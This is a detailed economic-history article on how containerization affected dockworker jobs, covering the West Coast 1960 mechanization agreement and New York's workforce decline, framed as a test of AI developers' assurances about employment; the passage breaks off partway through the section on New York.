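# Containerization and dockworkers' jobs: a test for AI developers' assurances about work

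## Dock work before and after the container

Containerization is the movement of goods in standard steel or aluminium boxes that pass unopened between ship, truck and train. From the late 1950s it replaced break-bulk handling, in which dockworkers (longshoremen in the United States, dockers in Britain) loaded crates, bags and barrels piece by piece. In *Port Dockworkers*, Talley reports that US dockworker jobs fell from 80,000 in 1967 to 11,400 in 1986, and names containerization and the privatization of ports among the causes of a worldwide decline.

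Employers, unions, port authorities and governments made public forecasts about dockworkers' jobs while the container was still new. Some of these forecasts were assurances, meaning statements by a technology's promoters that workers would not be harmed or would gain. We can now check the forecasts against sixty years of outcomes. Companies that develop artificial intelligence give similar assurances today, and the docks provide an unusually long record of how such statements turn out. Understanding that record requires knowing what work dockworkers did and what people counted as a dock "job".

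### Working a break-bulk ship

A truck brought loose cargo to the head of the pier, and longshoremen took over at its tailgate. According to the US Supreme Court's description in a 1980 case about dock contracts, they checked and sorted the goods, put them on pallets, moved the pallets by forklift to the ship's side and lifted them into the hold with a sling or hook. Inside the hold, other men took the pallets apart and stowed each piece. According to the National Research Council's *Case Studies in Maritime Innovation* (1978), planning this stowage took great skill, because several shipments usually shared a hold. The men had to separate the shipments with timber, and cargo for a later port could easily end up on top of cargo for an earlier one. At the destination port, other dockworkers did the same work in reverse.

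Dockworkers worked in gangs, each handling one hatch of the ship. *Manpower Utilization* (1964), a US Department of Labor study of the Texas ports of Houston and Galveston, reported that the usual Houston gang had 15 or 16 men. Eight worked in the hold, stowing cargo by hand. Three stood on deck, where two ran the winches and the foreman signalled to them. The other four or five, on the dock, hooked on loads, drove the forklifts and built the piles. More men in the hold would often have helped. An earlier study cited by the Department found that, for cargo needing hand stowage, output rose in proportion to the number of men in the hold, up to twelve.

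Employers hired these men for four or eight hours at a time, with no promise of more work. In Houston the stevedoring company (the contractor that loaded the ship) telephoned the union by seven in the evening to order gangs for the next morning. The union sent out the foremen with the lowest earnings so far that year. About 45 minutes before work began, each foreman picked his gang in the hiring hall. He had to offer places first to men with 25 years' service, then to those with 20, and so on. The hold jobs went last, so the heaviest work fell to the newest men. A man could refuse any job, and a gang might have different members every day. Nearby Galveston had no seniority rule, and foremen there hired whom they liked.

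Dock work was casual labour, with men hired by the day or half-day and no promise of further work. This produced a standing surplus of men. Ships arrived irregularly, so a port needed a reserve for busy days, but the Department found far more men than even the peaks required in every port it studied except New York, which had kept a register of dockworkers since 1953. Almost anyone could pick up a day's work, and many did so only occasionally. In Houston, more than 7,000 men did some longshore work in a year, and about 30 percent of them averaged 11 hours for the whole year. The surplus cost employers little, since they owed a man nothing once his shift ended, but the regular men lost about 11 percent of the port's work to casuals.

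### From the factory to the hold

With a container, the shipper's employees can pack the goods at the factory and lock the door. A truck or train takes the box to the port, a crane lifts it off its chassis, and vertical rails guide it down into a slot in the ship. Nobody touches the contents until the box reaches the customer. The Supreme Court described the containers of the time as 20 to 40 feet long, with room for upwards of 30,000 pounds of freight.

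Containers were adopted to save ships' time as much as dockers' wages. The National Research Council's history put port costs at 60 percent or more of the system's total cost, depending on the route, and a ship earns nothing while it sits at a pier. Estimates of the time saved vary widely. *Time*'s *Shipping Better by the Box* gave the example of a port stay cut from 72 hours to 12. The Court cited one estimate of 36 to 48 hours, compared with seven or eight days for a conventional ship, and another of eight hours, compared with three days.

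The container eliminated several dock tasks: unloading trucks at the tailgate, sorting and palletizing cargo on the pier, and above all stowing it by hand, which had occupied half of each gang. Other tasks moved elsewhere. Workers still pack containers ("stuffing") and unpack them ("stripping"), but they can do so at a factory or at the depot of a consolidator, a firm that combines small shipments into one container. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, adds that longshoremen had tracked cargo, moved it to and from dockside warehouses, repaired the equipment and worked out how to load each ship so that it stayed stable. Computers later took over much of the tracking and planning, and the warehouses and repair shops moved miles inland.

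New jobs appeared on the pier too. A terminal needs people to drive the big cranes, drive the tractors and stacking vehicles in the yard, fasten the boxes on deck, and plan where each one goes. But the work takes far fewer people than before. By the late 1970s the cranes commonly moved 30 or 40 containers an hour. According to the National Research Council's history, a conservative estimate is that cargo-handling productivity rose to thirty times the break-bulk rate.

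Whether packing done inland was still "dock work" became a legal question. Under East Coast contract rules that began in 1969, longshoremen kept the right to pack and unpack certain containers that would otherwise have been packed or unpacked within 50 miles of the port. About 80 percent of containers crossed the piers unopened. Truckers and consolidators objected to the rules. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears such complaints, agreed with them, reasoning that longshoremen had never packed containers away from the pier and so were claiming other people's jobs. In 1980 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Board should have looked first at what longshoremen did before the container, and then at how closely the work they now claimed was related to that earlier work. The four dissenting justices thought the Board was right. The Court sent the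 case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

Displacement means that technology takes over work people did, so that the work takes fewer hours of human labour. Augmentation means that technology raises what a worker can do while the worker stays in the job. The container did both. A longshoreman who learned to drive a container crane moved far more cargo in a shift than he had with a hook, while the eight men in the hold had nothing left to stow. A promoter could have described the crane driver's gains truthfully without mentioning the men in the hold.

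### The first ten years

The first container voyage left Newark, New Jersey, for Houston on 26 April 1956. The trucking owner Malcom McLean had converted a wartime oil tanker, the *Ideal-X*, to carry truck-sized boxes on its deck. The historian Stephen Mihm, writing in the Taipei Times in 2024, reports that cranes loaded a box every seven minutes, and that loading cost 16 cents a tonne, against an average of $5.83 for loose cargo on a ship of that size. This 97 percent cut leaves out the cost of packing the boxes beforehand.

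For the next decade containers were used mainly in American domestic shipping. McLean's company converted six freighters to carry only containers in 1957 and 1958, four for the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and two for Puerto Rico, where trouble with the dockworkers delayed the service by several months. In the Pacific, the Matson line sent its first 20 containers from San Francisco to Hawaii on 31 August 1958, on the deck of an ordinary freighter, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2002). Grace Line tried a route to Venezuela in 1961 with two converted ships, but it failed when the dock unions there refused to handle the containers.

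The turning point came in 1966, when McLean's company, by then called Sea-Land, announced a weekly container service to Europe and its competitors hurried to follow. Even so, containers carried only 3 percent of the Port of New York's general cargo that year. By 1978 the world had more than 500 ships that carried only containers, and about one and a half million containers. Anyone who forecast dock jobs in the early or middle 1960s was predicting the effects of something that most longshoremen on the Atlantic coast had hardly seen.

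### Five things a forecast about "jobs" can measure

Much of the later argument comes from people using one word for different quantities. A forecast about dock jobs can concern any of these:

- Hours per ton, the labour that each ton of cargo takes. On the US West Coast the employers' association, PMA (1999), calculated that output rose from 3.3 tons per paid hour in 1980/81 to 8.7 in 1993/94, which means that hours per ton fell by about 62 percent. Even this depends on whose hours one counts: leaving out mechanics, planners and grain-elevator workers makes productivity look somewhat higher.
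- Total hours of dock work in a port or a country. This depends on how much cargo arrives as well as on hours per ton, so it can rise while hours per ton fall.
- The number of registered workers, the men on an official list whom employers must hire before anyone else. A register can shrink through layoffs, but it can also shrink through attrition, when a port does not replace those who retire, die or leave.
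- What happened to the incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the technology arrived. A job guarantee, an enforceable promise of employment or income, usually covers registered incumbents only. It does nothing for the son who would have followed his father onto the docks.
- Jobs in the locality or in the whole economy. A warehouse 60 miles inland may hire while the pier lets men go, and cheaper shipping may create work in places with no port at all.

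The job security of current workers, the size of an occupation and total employment can move in different directions in the same years. *Technological change and employment* (Mark, 1987) summarized three decades of studies by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics and reported that relatively few employees had lost their jobs to new technology, because firms had mostly moved them to other work. It also reported that employment of typesetters had declined sharply with electronic composition, and that total US employment had grown by a third between 1972 and 1986. The evidence came from visits and interviews at firms that had mostly planned for the change and did not hire by the half-day, so the finding on layoffs may not apply to casual dock labour.

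It is harder to follow the workers who already had dock jobs, because an industry's statistics stop counting people who leave it. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) traced individual dockworkers through 40 years of census records in Britain, where separate rules governed dock labour.

### The arithmetic of a headcount

One identity connects the first three quantities:

workers = tons of cargo × hours per ton ÷ hours per worker

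By definition, the number of dockworkers equals the total hours of work (tons of cargo times hours per ton) divided by the hours each worker gets. A hypothetical port might handle a million tons a year at two hours a ton, with men who average 1,000 hours each. After containers arrive, cargo doubles and hours per ton fall by 80 percent.

| | Before | After, same hours each | After, more hours each |
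|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of cargo | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Hours per ton | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total hours | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Hours per worker | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Workers | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |

Total hours fall by 60 percent because the port handles twice the cargo with a fifth of the labour per unit. Cargo would have had to grow fivefold to keep total hours steady. If the remaining men still average 1,000 hours, the headcount also falls by 60 percent. If they average 1,600, it falls by 75 percent, from 2,000 to 500.

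Suppose that 500 of the original 2,000 men were regulars who worked 1,600 hours a year, and the other 1,500 were casuals who averaged 800. Afterwards the regulars work the same hours as before, and the casuals have none. The employers' association can truthfully say that no regular has lost an hour of work, the union that the port has lost 60 percent of its work, and the town's shopkeepers that three quarters of the men who used to draw dock wages no longer do.

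The number of dockworkers can change without any new machinery if the hours each one works change. In Houston about 2,600 men worked 700 hours or more a year. They averaged about 1,900 hours and did 89 percent of the work. Roughly 2,900 men working those hours could have done all the longshore work that more than 7,000 had shared. A port that ended casual hiring (decasualization) could thus have reported losing more than half its dockworkers with no drop in cargo or total hours worked. The Department's average for a single week was 2,178 longshoremen, so "the number of dockworkers in Houston" in the early 1960s could mean 7,000, 2,600 or 2,200.

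American railways illustrate the identity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1966), traffic grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1957 and 1964, output per hour grew by 6.0 percent a year, and employment fell by 5.5 percent a year, which is almost exactly what the identity gives if hours per worker stayed the same. In the ten years before 1957, traffic shrank by 1.1 percent a year and output per hour grew by 3.7 percent, but employment fell by only 3.1 percent a year. Hours per worker must have dropped by about 1.6 percent a year, which spread the remaining work over more people. From 1947 to 1964, railway employment halved, from 1.35 million to 665,000.

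Those calculations don't show how the railwaymen fared. A 1963 arbitration award let the railways take firemen off freight and yard diesels, displacing 15,000 of them. Many retired, were promoted to engineer or found other work, on the railways or elsewhere. Most of those who got no other railway job received severance pay.

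## The US West Coast and the 1960 mechanization agreement

In October 1960, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) and the employers' Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) reached the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, under which Pacific coast longshoremen gave up their work rules in exchange for payments. Containers then carried about one ton in forty of the cargo on their docks. Both sides expected machinery to reduce dock work, and they settled beforehand what the employers would pay and which workers would get the money.

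### The rules the union had to sell

A coastwide strike in 1934 had given the longshoremen unusual power over their work. In each port, the union and the employers jointly ran a hiring hall that sent men out to jobs, but union members elected the dispatchers, who shared the work out evenly. The men also won rules that limited sling loads to 2,100 pounds and put eight men in each ship's hold, where in practice four rested while the other four worked. If goods came to the pier on a pallet, longshoremen had to set them down and load them onto another pallet before they could go aboard.

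According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), the employers had offered since the early 1950s to guarantee wages in return for a free hand. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports that leaders of the union, the ILWU, saw trucks and railways taking over the coastal trade because dock labour cost so much. They also feared that the government would impose a worse settlement if they held out. The union had few allies by then. The CIO, its national federation, had expelled it in 1950 on charges of communist domination, and the government had tried three times to deport its Australian-born president, Harry Bridges.

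In 1957, after a study of likely trends in shipping, the union's leaders informally decided to let the employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen held in their work rules. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, quotes the union's conclusion that it could probably negotiate a contract allowing labour-saving machinery in full, with "maximum protection for the welfare of the workers". As conditions, the leaders wanted no speed-up, no new dangers, and nobody thrown out of the industry. They also wanted a shorter day for the same pay, better pensions, and a guarantee of the usual weekly pay if machines reduced the work.

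Treating the rules as property implied that the men then on the register owned them and could sell them. Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco longshoreman and well-known author, rejected this. He said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited from an earlier one.

### The terms

The two sides began with an interim deal in the summer of 1959. The employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund during the first year, and the union agreed to allow labour-saving devices. The employers could not yet cut gang sizes. Both sides promised to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, less normal attrition. They did not decide how to share the money.

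In April 1960, union delegates proposed giving every fully registered man the equivalent of 35 hours' straight-time pay a week. Their plan was to move surplus men to ports that had work, encourage older men to retire early, and pay unemployment benefit to those still short of hours. The final agreement, signed on 18 October 1960, followed this plan closely.

The employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years from January 1961. With the $1.5 million from 1959, this made a fund of $29 million. About $3 million a year was for retirement, death and disability benefits. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension, and he could leave at 62 and draw the money in monthly instalments until 65. The other $2 million a year paid for the weekly earnings guarantee, which applied only if mechanization alone had reduced the work. The agreement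 also banned layoffs caused by automation.

In return, the employers could install machinery without union opposition. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four, though hand-stowed cargo still required six men to unload and eight to load. Pallets could go straight from truck to ship. The 2,100-pound limit no longer applied where the method of work had changed, but remained for loads that men built and moved by hand. The union could still file a grievance if it thought a particular job too heavy.

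Only fully registered longshoremen, known as "A" men, had a claim on the fund. The "B" men below them were partly registered workers whom the union and employers had begun to recruit in 1959. B men paid union dues but had no vote, and they chose from the jobs the A men had left, usually in the hold. Casuals ranked below the B men and received none of the regular fringe benefits. Because the hall filled jobs in this order, a fall in work would affect the casuals first, then the B men, and the A men last.

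Longshoremen approved the agreement by about two to one.

### What the two sides expected

The parties described the fund as compensation for expected reductions in work, so both expected the registered men to have fewer hours at some point before the agreement ended in mid-1966. The Bureau's detailed summary of the settlement contains no estimate of how many hours or jobs would be lost.

The sum set aside for the guarantee suggests roughly how large a loss of work the parties were prepared for. At the basic wage of $2.82 an hour in the second half of 1960, $2 million a year would have paid for about 709,000 hours, or about 3 percent of the 23.8 million hours that longshoremen on the coast worked in 1960. The guarantee covered only A men who fell below 35 hours a week, so the parties could have expected a larger total loss and counted on B men and casuals to take the rest. Still, a fund this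 small shows that they expected only a modest decline over five years. Half the work was lost in the following decade.

The employers expected savings. Under the agreement, as quoted in the Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, they were to be "relieved of the use of unnecessary men" and of practices that slowed the turnaround of ships.

### The 1960s: more cargo, and as many hours as before

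Keesling reprints the PMA's figures for 1960 to 1977. The cargo figures include all general cargo but only one fifth of dry bulk, which takes much less labour per ton. The table leaves out 1971 and 1972 because of a long strike.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (million) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1962 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 0.93 | $4.99 |
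| 1964 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 1.04 | $4.88 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
| 1968 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 1.50 | $4.28 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1973 | 46.1 | 15.7 | 2.93 | $3.33 |
| 1975 | 43.2 | 12.1 | 3.57 | $3.44 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

The forecast looked right at first, as hours fell by 11 percent between 1960 and 1962. Then cargo began to grow. By 1966 longshoremen worked 12 percent more hours than in 1960, even though they moved 40 percent more cargo per hour. The guarantee applied only if the average working week fell below 35 hours, which never happened, so none of the money for it was used for that purpose.

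Part of the reason was the Vietnam War. Stan Weir, a San Francisco longshoreman and critic of the agreement, wrote that war shipments were the main reason there had been no widespread unemployment on the docks (Weir 1967, in *B Men and Automation*). The timing fits, since cargo rose by a third between 1964 and 1966, as the United States built up its forces. If cargo had stayed at its 1964 level while productivity rose as it did, dockworkers would have worked about 20 million hours in 1966, 16 percent fewer than in 1960. But Weir gives no tonnage for military cargo, and trade with Asia was growing too, so the war may explain only part of the difference.

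Two books supply most of the detailed evidence on how the agreement worked. Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) is an academic study published by the University of California Press, and Keesling, who cites it, mentions no tie between Hartman and either party. Lincoln Fairley, who wrote *Facing Mechanization* (1979), was the ILWU's research director from 1946 to 1967 and took part in the negotiations, according to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023), which summarizes Fairley's book.

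Hartman estimated that productivity was about 20 percent above its 1960 level by 1963 and 32 percent above it by 1964. The PMA's figures for tons per hour show increases of 15 and 24 percent. The gap may partly reflect changes in the mix of cargo, which also affect tons per hour. The PMA kept detailed productivity records for 1960 to 1963, then abandoned them as statistically unacceptable. Hartman attributed the gains mainly to the removal of the old work rules. In the first years, employers raised output per hour by using smaller gangs and lifting heavier loads, without needing many containers.

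Many longshoremen saw this as the speed-up that the agreement had ruled out, and they called the heavier slings "Bridges loads". Weir, citing a bulletin of the San Francisco local, wrote that the accident rate rose by 20 percent in the first year, while the rate on the East Coast fell slightly. In 1963 the union's leaders began pressing the employers to mechanize faster. "We intend to push to make the addition of machines compulsory," Bridges told the employers' negotiators. The shipping lines hesitated to spend the money, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches.

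The employers' labour cost per ton stayed at about $5 between 1960 and 1966, because the cost of an hour's labour rose by about 43 percent and used up the whole gain in productivity. Published estimates of the employers' savings, such as the $120 million that Keesling cites for the first agreement, therefore compare their actual costs with what they would have paid under the old rules. The cost per ton dropped sharply only after 1967. By 1970 containers carried 8.7 million tons on the West Coast, up from 494,000 in 1960.

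### The 1966 renewal

The income guarantee had gone unused for five and a half years, so the negotiators in 1966 left it out of the new five-year contract, which did not promise anyone a job either. Keesling reports that the union and employers distributed a $13 million surplus, with $1,223 going to each of 8,726 A men. Those payments total only $10.7 million, close to the $11 million that the employers had promised for the guarantee, so the $13 million may include payments to other groups.

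Under the contract, the employers agreed to pay $6.9 million a year for five years, or $34.5 million in all, toward retirement. A longshoreman aged 62 or over with 25 years' service could now retire with $13,000. To discourage men from waiting for a better offer, the contract cut this sum by $83.33 for every month a man stayed on after qualifying, up to $3,000. The monthly pension rose from $165 to $235. Wages were to rise by 90 cents an hour over the five years, the largest increase the longshoremen had ever negotiated.

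The contract also contained clause 9.43, which let employers hire skilled men permanently. These "steady men" went directly to the same company each day instead of waiting their turn in the hiring hall. Union officials said the clause would affect only a few men in each port, according to Weir (2012), *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* (a chapter dated to about 1983 and posted on a labour-history website in 2012). Once containers arrived in quantity, employers used the clause to staff their cranes.

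The vote was closer this time, with 42 percent against. Weir reports that the contract lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle and passed because of San Francisco, where retired members could vote.

The members gave up the income guarantee in the year hours peaked. Hours stayed above the 1960 level until 1969, then fell by 19 percent in 1970, although cargo hardly changed. By 1975 longshoremen were working half the hours they had worked in 1969. The union and the employers correctly expected in 1960 that machines would take work away, but the loss came about ten years later than they had planned for and was far larger. By then, the income guarantee designed for it had expired.

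### The strike of 1971–72

Work was already scarce when the second contract ran out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969 — July 1975* (1974) gives the fullest account of what followed. The union asked for a full week's work or pay for every man. It also wanted its members to pack and unpack containers, which employers were assigning to warehouse workers in the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. In 1969 the PMA had agreed that ILWU members would handle mixed loads at stations on or near the docks. The agreement did not cover containers that shippers filled at their own factories, which were the great majority.

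About 15,000 longshoremen stopped work on 1 July 1971, in the first coastwide strike for 23 years. The steady men were the main grievance in San Francisco. President Nixon obtained a court injunction in October that sent the strikers back to work for 80 days. They walked out again on 17 January 1972 and returned on 21 February, after 134 days on strike in total.

The new contract restored an income guarantee. A men would receive at least 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18, with the employers' total cost capped at $5.2 million a year. The employers also agreed to a tax of one dollar a ton on containers that anyone outside the union packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. But the government's Pay Board, which then controlled wages, cut the first year's raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. In May 1972 a federal judge struck down the container tax, and in June a judge also ruled against the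 older clause that had reserved mixed loads for ILWU labour. Employers kept their steady men, though an arbitrator limited each to 22 days a month.

Boyden, in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, blames the union's leaders for the weak result. The union had no strike fund, so the strikers lived on what they earned by loading military cargo, which also kept the largest shipping lines sailing at a profit. Canadian longshoremen, who worked under a separate contract, handled American freight that shippers had diverted to British Columbia. When Bridges extended the old contract past Christmas, the number of ships a strike could trap in West Coast ports fell from 230 to 47. Boyden writes as an opponent of Bridges, but the Bureau's account of the final terms supports the view that the strike settled little. Travis Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, concludes that the strike left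 open who would control the pace of mechanization.

### The register after 1970

The employers and the union counted 16,002 registered men in 1960 and 14,381 in 1970, a fall of 10 percent. Over the same decade, membership among longshoremen in the East and Gulf Coast union fell by 35 percent, from 27,998 to 18,197. That union had resisted the new methods and later won an income guarantee of its own. Fairley credits the West Coast agreement with attracting traffic. The faster growth of Pacific trade must have helped too, and comparing the coasts does not show how much each contributed.

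The West Coast figure fell faster in the 1970s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) counts 16,428 longshoremen, clerks and foremen in 1958 and 11,401 in 1975, a fall of 31 percent. It adds that the joint limits on hiring had reduced the effect on the regular workforce. Weir agrees that employers dismissed no registered man because of automation. The union and employers stopped recruiting in the late 1960s and let the register shrink by attrition.

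Between 1960 and 1975 total hours fell by 49 percent, but the register shrank by only 29 percent because attrition was too slow to keep pace with the machines. Letting hours per worker fall protected the headcount. Total hours divided by the number of registered men fell from about 1,500 in 1960 to 1,370 in 1970 and 1,060 in 1975. These averages are rough, since casuals worked some of the hours, but the decline is clear.

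The pay guarantee was meant to make up the difference but did so only in part. After 1973 employers could pay out no more than one fifty-second of the annual sum in any week. Weir found that under the 1975 contract so many men claimed that some cheques came to 58 percent of the promised amount. The shortage of work was also uneven. Steady men worked long hours, while in the big ports the men who still went through the hall were lucky to get three days a week.

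Yet average earnings rose. Fairley reports that A men earned an average of $8,626 in 1970 and $16,410 in 1977, an increase of 90 percent, while consumer prices rose by a little over half. Wage rates had risen, and more of the men now held skilled jobs. Earnings kept rising long afterwards. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Update* (1998), longshoremen and clerks with A status averaged $17,650 in 1977 and $82,049 in 1997, a rise well ahead of inflation. The men who had stayed on the register, and the few who later joined them, belonged to a small and very well-paid occupation.

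### Work that left the pier

The agreement protected registered men against machines on the dock but did much less to protect them when the work moved elsewhere. In the 1970s shippers began sending containers from Japan across the United States by rail, and Weir describes Reno-Sparks in Nevada growing into a freight centre for eleven western states. Workers there packed and unpacked containers hundreds of miles from any hiring hall.

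Computers took clerical work in the same way. In 2002 the PMA and the ILWU fought over new cargo-tracking technology, and the IWW, a small radical union, reported that as many as 600 union jobs could be lost as workers retired. Ten years later a few hundred office clerks struck at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Thousands of longshoremen refused to cross their picket lines, and the stoppage affected about $1 billion in trade a day. Employers at those two ports have since introduced driverless cranes and vehicles.

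Levinson, who wrote about the clerks' strike as it ended, argues that nobody could have foreseen in 1960 that computers and inland depots would take over this work. This is persuasive for computers but less so for the depots, which some longshoremen apparently did foresee. A man from Hilo, Hawaii, told Weir about a meeting with Bridges soon after containers and bulk loading reached the islands, in about 1956. The members had asked to follow the containers wherever they went and unload them there, "even if it's to a supermarket uptown". Bridges told them that it would not work like that. The man was recalling this nearly twenty years later, knowing how things had turned out, so he may have remembered the demand as clearer than it was. But longshoremen in the 1950s could easily have asked who would employ the packers if shippers could pack the containers themselves.

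Hawaiian longshoremen worked under a separate contract, outside the agreement. The Hilo man said that with mechanization the port had gone from 370 longshoremen to 35, and that in 1958 the first group to be let go received $850 each to move their families to the mainland.

### Critics and defenders

Fairley concluded in 1979 that "no one has been laid off, earnings have risen", and that West Coast longshoremen had a unique degree of lifetime security. Fairley conceded that the men had suffered a temporary setback, but blamed it mostly on developments nobody had anticipated. The union had been making a similar case since the early 1960s. When the writer Harvey Swados attacked the plan, a reply in *The West Coast Longshore Contract*, published in Dissent, complained that he had listed its faults and left out what longshoremen gained.

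Weir's objections concern the casuals, whom this defence leaves out. They had no formal tie to the union or the employers, and few writers on the industry mention them. In some years of the 1950s they did as much as a tenth of San Francisco's longshore work, and the more regular among them averaged two days a week at busy times. Hundreds of poor families depended on this work to get by. The casuals lost it in the early 1960s, and no fund compensated them.

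The B men fared better than the casuals, but their work helped finance a retirement bonus for the A men that they could not collect themselves. In 1963 the union and employers expelled 82 B men, most of them black, from the San Francisco docks after secret proceedings. Weir, who was one of the 82, saw the expulsions as a warning to the rest. The charges were disciplinary, so these men were not replaced by machines, but the expulsions show how little protection B men had. Those who stayed often did reach full status eventually. Boyden points out that they reached it just as the jobs were disappearing, and that they became some of the most active supporters of the 1971 strike.

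Weir also mourned the loss of work in pairs. Longshoremen had often kept the same partner for years and gone to the hall, the ship and lunch with him, whereas a crane or tractor driver works alone. Herb Mills, a longshoreman who became secretary-treasurer of the San Francisco local, also wrote in the 1970s about what modernization had done to the waterfront community. Most longshoremen were the sons, brothers-in-law or nephews of longshoremen. In Los Angeles, a son who had to support the family after his father's death had a contractual right to his father's job. When recruitment stopped, those families lost the prospect of jobs for younger relatives, which no individual worker had been promised.

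Both accounts fit the record. Weir, the agreement's harshest critic, says that no registered West Coast man lost his place to automation, and Fairley, who helped to negotiate it, admits that membership declined. The union and the employers kept their central promise to the A men of 1960, who stayed on the register and ended up with higher pay. The promise of steady income was weaker. It lapsed from 1966 to 1972, and afterwards the employers often paid only part of the income. Neither promise covered the casuals or the next generation of dockworkers.

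### The 90 percent figure

Many accounts say that the agreement, or the container, eliminated 90 percent of West Coast dock jobs, but none cites a count that supports the figure. The earliest version here is Boyden's forecast, from about 1972, that containers "might ultimately render 90% of their jobs obsolete". By 2012 the introduction to Weir's chapter on the labour-history website gave a 90 percent reduction of the workforce as a fact, though Weir's own text does not contain the figure.

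*Bush Threatens Dockers Right to Strike* (Bacon, 2002) reports that longshore jobs fell from over 100,000 to 10,500. The second number is consistent with the register, but the first is not, at least for the years when containers arrived. The 1958 contract covered about 18,000 employees. If 100,000 people had shared the 23.8 million hours worked in 1960, each would have averaged 238 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Even in 1976, the whole ILWU had only 55,000 members, including warehouse workers and the sugar and pineapple workers of Hawaii.

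The figure may come from the fall in hours worked per ship rather than in jobs. According to the Oakland Museum's text, which draws on a book co-written by the ILWU official Louis Goldblatt, containers cut the longshore work on one ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, a fall of 92 percent. Jobs would have fallen by the same percentage only if the amount of cargo had stayed the same, but cargo on the coast nearly tripled between 1960 and 1977.

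A loss of close to 90 percent is harder to rule out for individual ports than for the whole coast. Fortune (2017), citing experts whom the journalist Alexis Madrigal interviewed, reports that close to 90 percent of dockworkers in some urban ports, including San Francisco, lost their jobs within 15 years of the container's arrival. Shipping had largely left San Francisco's piers by the mid-1970s, but much of the cargo moved across the bay to Oakland, so a count of jobs on the San Francisco waterfront would overstate how many longshoremen lost their work. Across the whole coast, the number of registered workers fell 31 percent from 1958 to 1975, while hours fell 49 percent and hours per ton fell 82 percent from 1960 to 1977.

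## New York: the 1964 federal forecast and the 1967 Port Authority assurance

The Port of New York lost almost half its dockworkers before containers entered its foreign trade. The number of longshoremen and checkers (the men who count and record cargo) who worked there at some point in the contract year fell from 51,282 in 1951–52 to 27,134 in 1961–62. The port covers the New York and New Jersey sides of the harbour, and it handled about a fifth of the country's general cargo.

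Two public bodies then published forecasts that affected the remaining men. In 1964 the US Department of Labor expected containers to spread slowly, but in 1967 the Port of New York Authority, the New York and New Jersey agency building the new container terminals, expected them to spread fast. It added that no regular longshoreman had lost his job to containers.

### A workforce halved without containers

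Until 1953, New York's longshoremen got work through the "shape-up", in which men gathered at the head of a pier each morning and a hiring boss picked the ones he wanted. According to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report 1973-1974*, up to 40,000 men turned out for about 17,000 jobs. Bosses could demand part of a man's wages for hiring him, and loan sharks lent to the men who went without work.

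New York and New Jersey set up the Commission in 1953, after public hearings on waterfront crime. It registered every dockworker and moved hiring into its own indoor centres. From June 1955 it also went through the register twice a year and struck off men who had neither worked nor looked for work on a set number of days. David Stowe, in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, attributes the change in the workforce largely to this system. Stowe directed the Department of Labor's study of the docks, and his paper gives the share of men who worked different numbers of hours. Applied to the totals, the shares give these approximate numbers:

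| Hours worked in the year | Men, 1951–52 | Men, 1961–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 17,900 | 1,900 |
| 100 to 699 | 9,000 | 2,700 |
| 700 to 1,599 | 10,800 | 7,500 |
| 1,600 or more | 13,500 | 15,000 |
| All | 51,282 | 27,134 |

Men who had worked fewer than 100 hours in the year made up two thirds of the fall. The number working 1,600 hours or more, which Stowe treated as full employment, rose by about 1,500. Total hours also rose, from 37.8 million in 1954 to 42.0 million in 1962, according to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Tenth Annual Report 1963-1964*. The later figure includes carpenters, coopers and maintenance men whom the earlier one left out, so the real increase was smaller. The Commission had a reason to praise its own work, since it had to argue in its reports that the port still needed it, but Stowe, who worked for the federal government, came to the same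 view.

By 1976–77 the port had 11,587 longshoremen and checkers, 77 percent fewer than in 1951–52. About three fifths of that loss had happened by the autumn of 1962. Anyone who attributes the whole fall to the container is therefore counting thousands of men who had worked a few days a year and whom the Commission had removed from the register. Measured from 1961–62, the fall is still 57 percent.

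### The forecast of slow growth

The federal study resulted from a strike. In 1962 the New York employers asked to reduce the size of the 20-man gang. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the East and Gulf Coast union, refused to discuss anything else until the employers dropped the demand. The strike closed every port from Maine to Texas for about a month. President Kennedy's mediators ended it in January 1963 with a settlement on pay and pensions that left gang size for the Department of Labor to study.

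Stowe's team had little more than a year to cover ten ports. They collected figures on dockworkers' ages, hours and earnings, and watched how each port hired men and loaded and unloaded ships. At each pier they interviewed managers and union representatives separately, for three to five hours at a time. When the two sides contradicted each other, the interviewer relied on what he had seen. The team then presented the results in person to both sides together, which took eight days in New York.

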